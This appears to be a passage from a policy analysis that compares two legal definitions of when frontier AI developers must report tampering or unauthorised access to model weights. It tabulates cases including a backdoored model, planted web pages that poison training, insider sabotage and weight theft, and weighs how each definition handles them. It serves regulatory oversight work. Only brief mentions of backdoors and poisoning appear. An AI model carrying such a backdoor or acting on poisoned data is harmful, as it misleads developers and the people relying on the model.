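*A developer with specific evidence of tampering, or of unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, must report it unless it can show within 72 hours that the event left no dangerous behaviour in any model it keeps and that no weights left its control.*

| Event | First definition | Second definition |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | Report | No report, if the developer can prove that the day-20 checkpoint is clean and no weights left |
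| Case B | Report | Report, unless the developer abandons the model or proves the backdoor harmless |
| Case C | Report | Report, unless logs prove that the intruder copied nothing |
| Case D | Report | Report, unless the developer can show that neither the agent nor the successor is dangerous |
| An honest bug ruins five days of training | No report | No report |
| An engineer skips review to fix a typing error | Report | No report |
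| A company plants pages that praise its toasters | Report | No report |
| A thief copies finished weights | No report | Report |
| An administrator secretly slows the network for 20 days | No report | No report |

The second definition gives developers a reason to keep good logs, because a developer that has them can avoid reporting in Case C. It also makes the difficulty of telling sabotage from bugs less of a problem, since the developer needs only evidence of tampering, not proof of a motive. But the developer judges its own evidence, and one that investigates carelessly may wrongly conclude that nothing dangerous remains. The developer would therefore have to keep that evidence for the state to inspect.

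The definition also misses the most important problem in Case A, the weakness that let one employee change the code. That weakness stays in place even if the developer throws away the corrupted model and proves that the rest is clean. In Case B, a developer that abandons the model has nothing to report even though the poisoned pages are still online.

A legislature could use both definitions. Events that meet the second would need a report within 72 hours, and developers would list everything else that meets the first in the summaries they already send each quarter. Minor events such as typing errors would then not distract regulators from emergencies, and a regulator could still see if the same control had failed four times in a year. Only large frontier developers have to send those summaries, so a company with $300 million in revenue that lost $133 million of work because of an employee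 would not have to list the incident unless the legislature also extended that duty.
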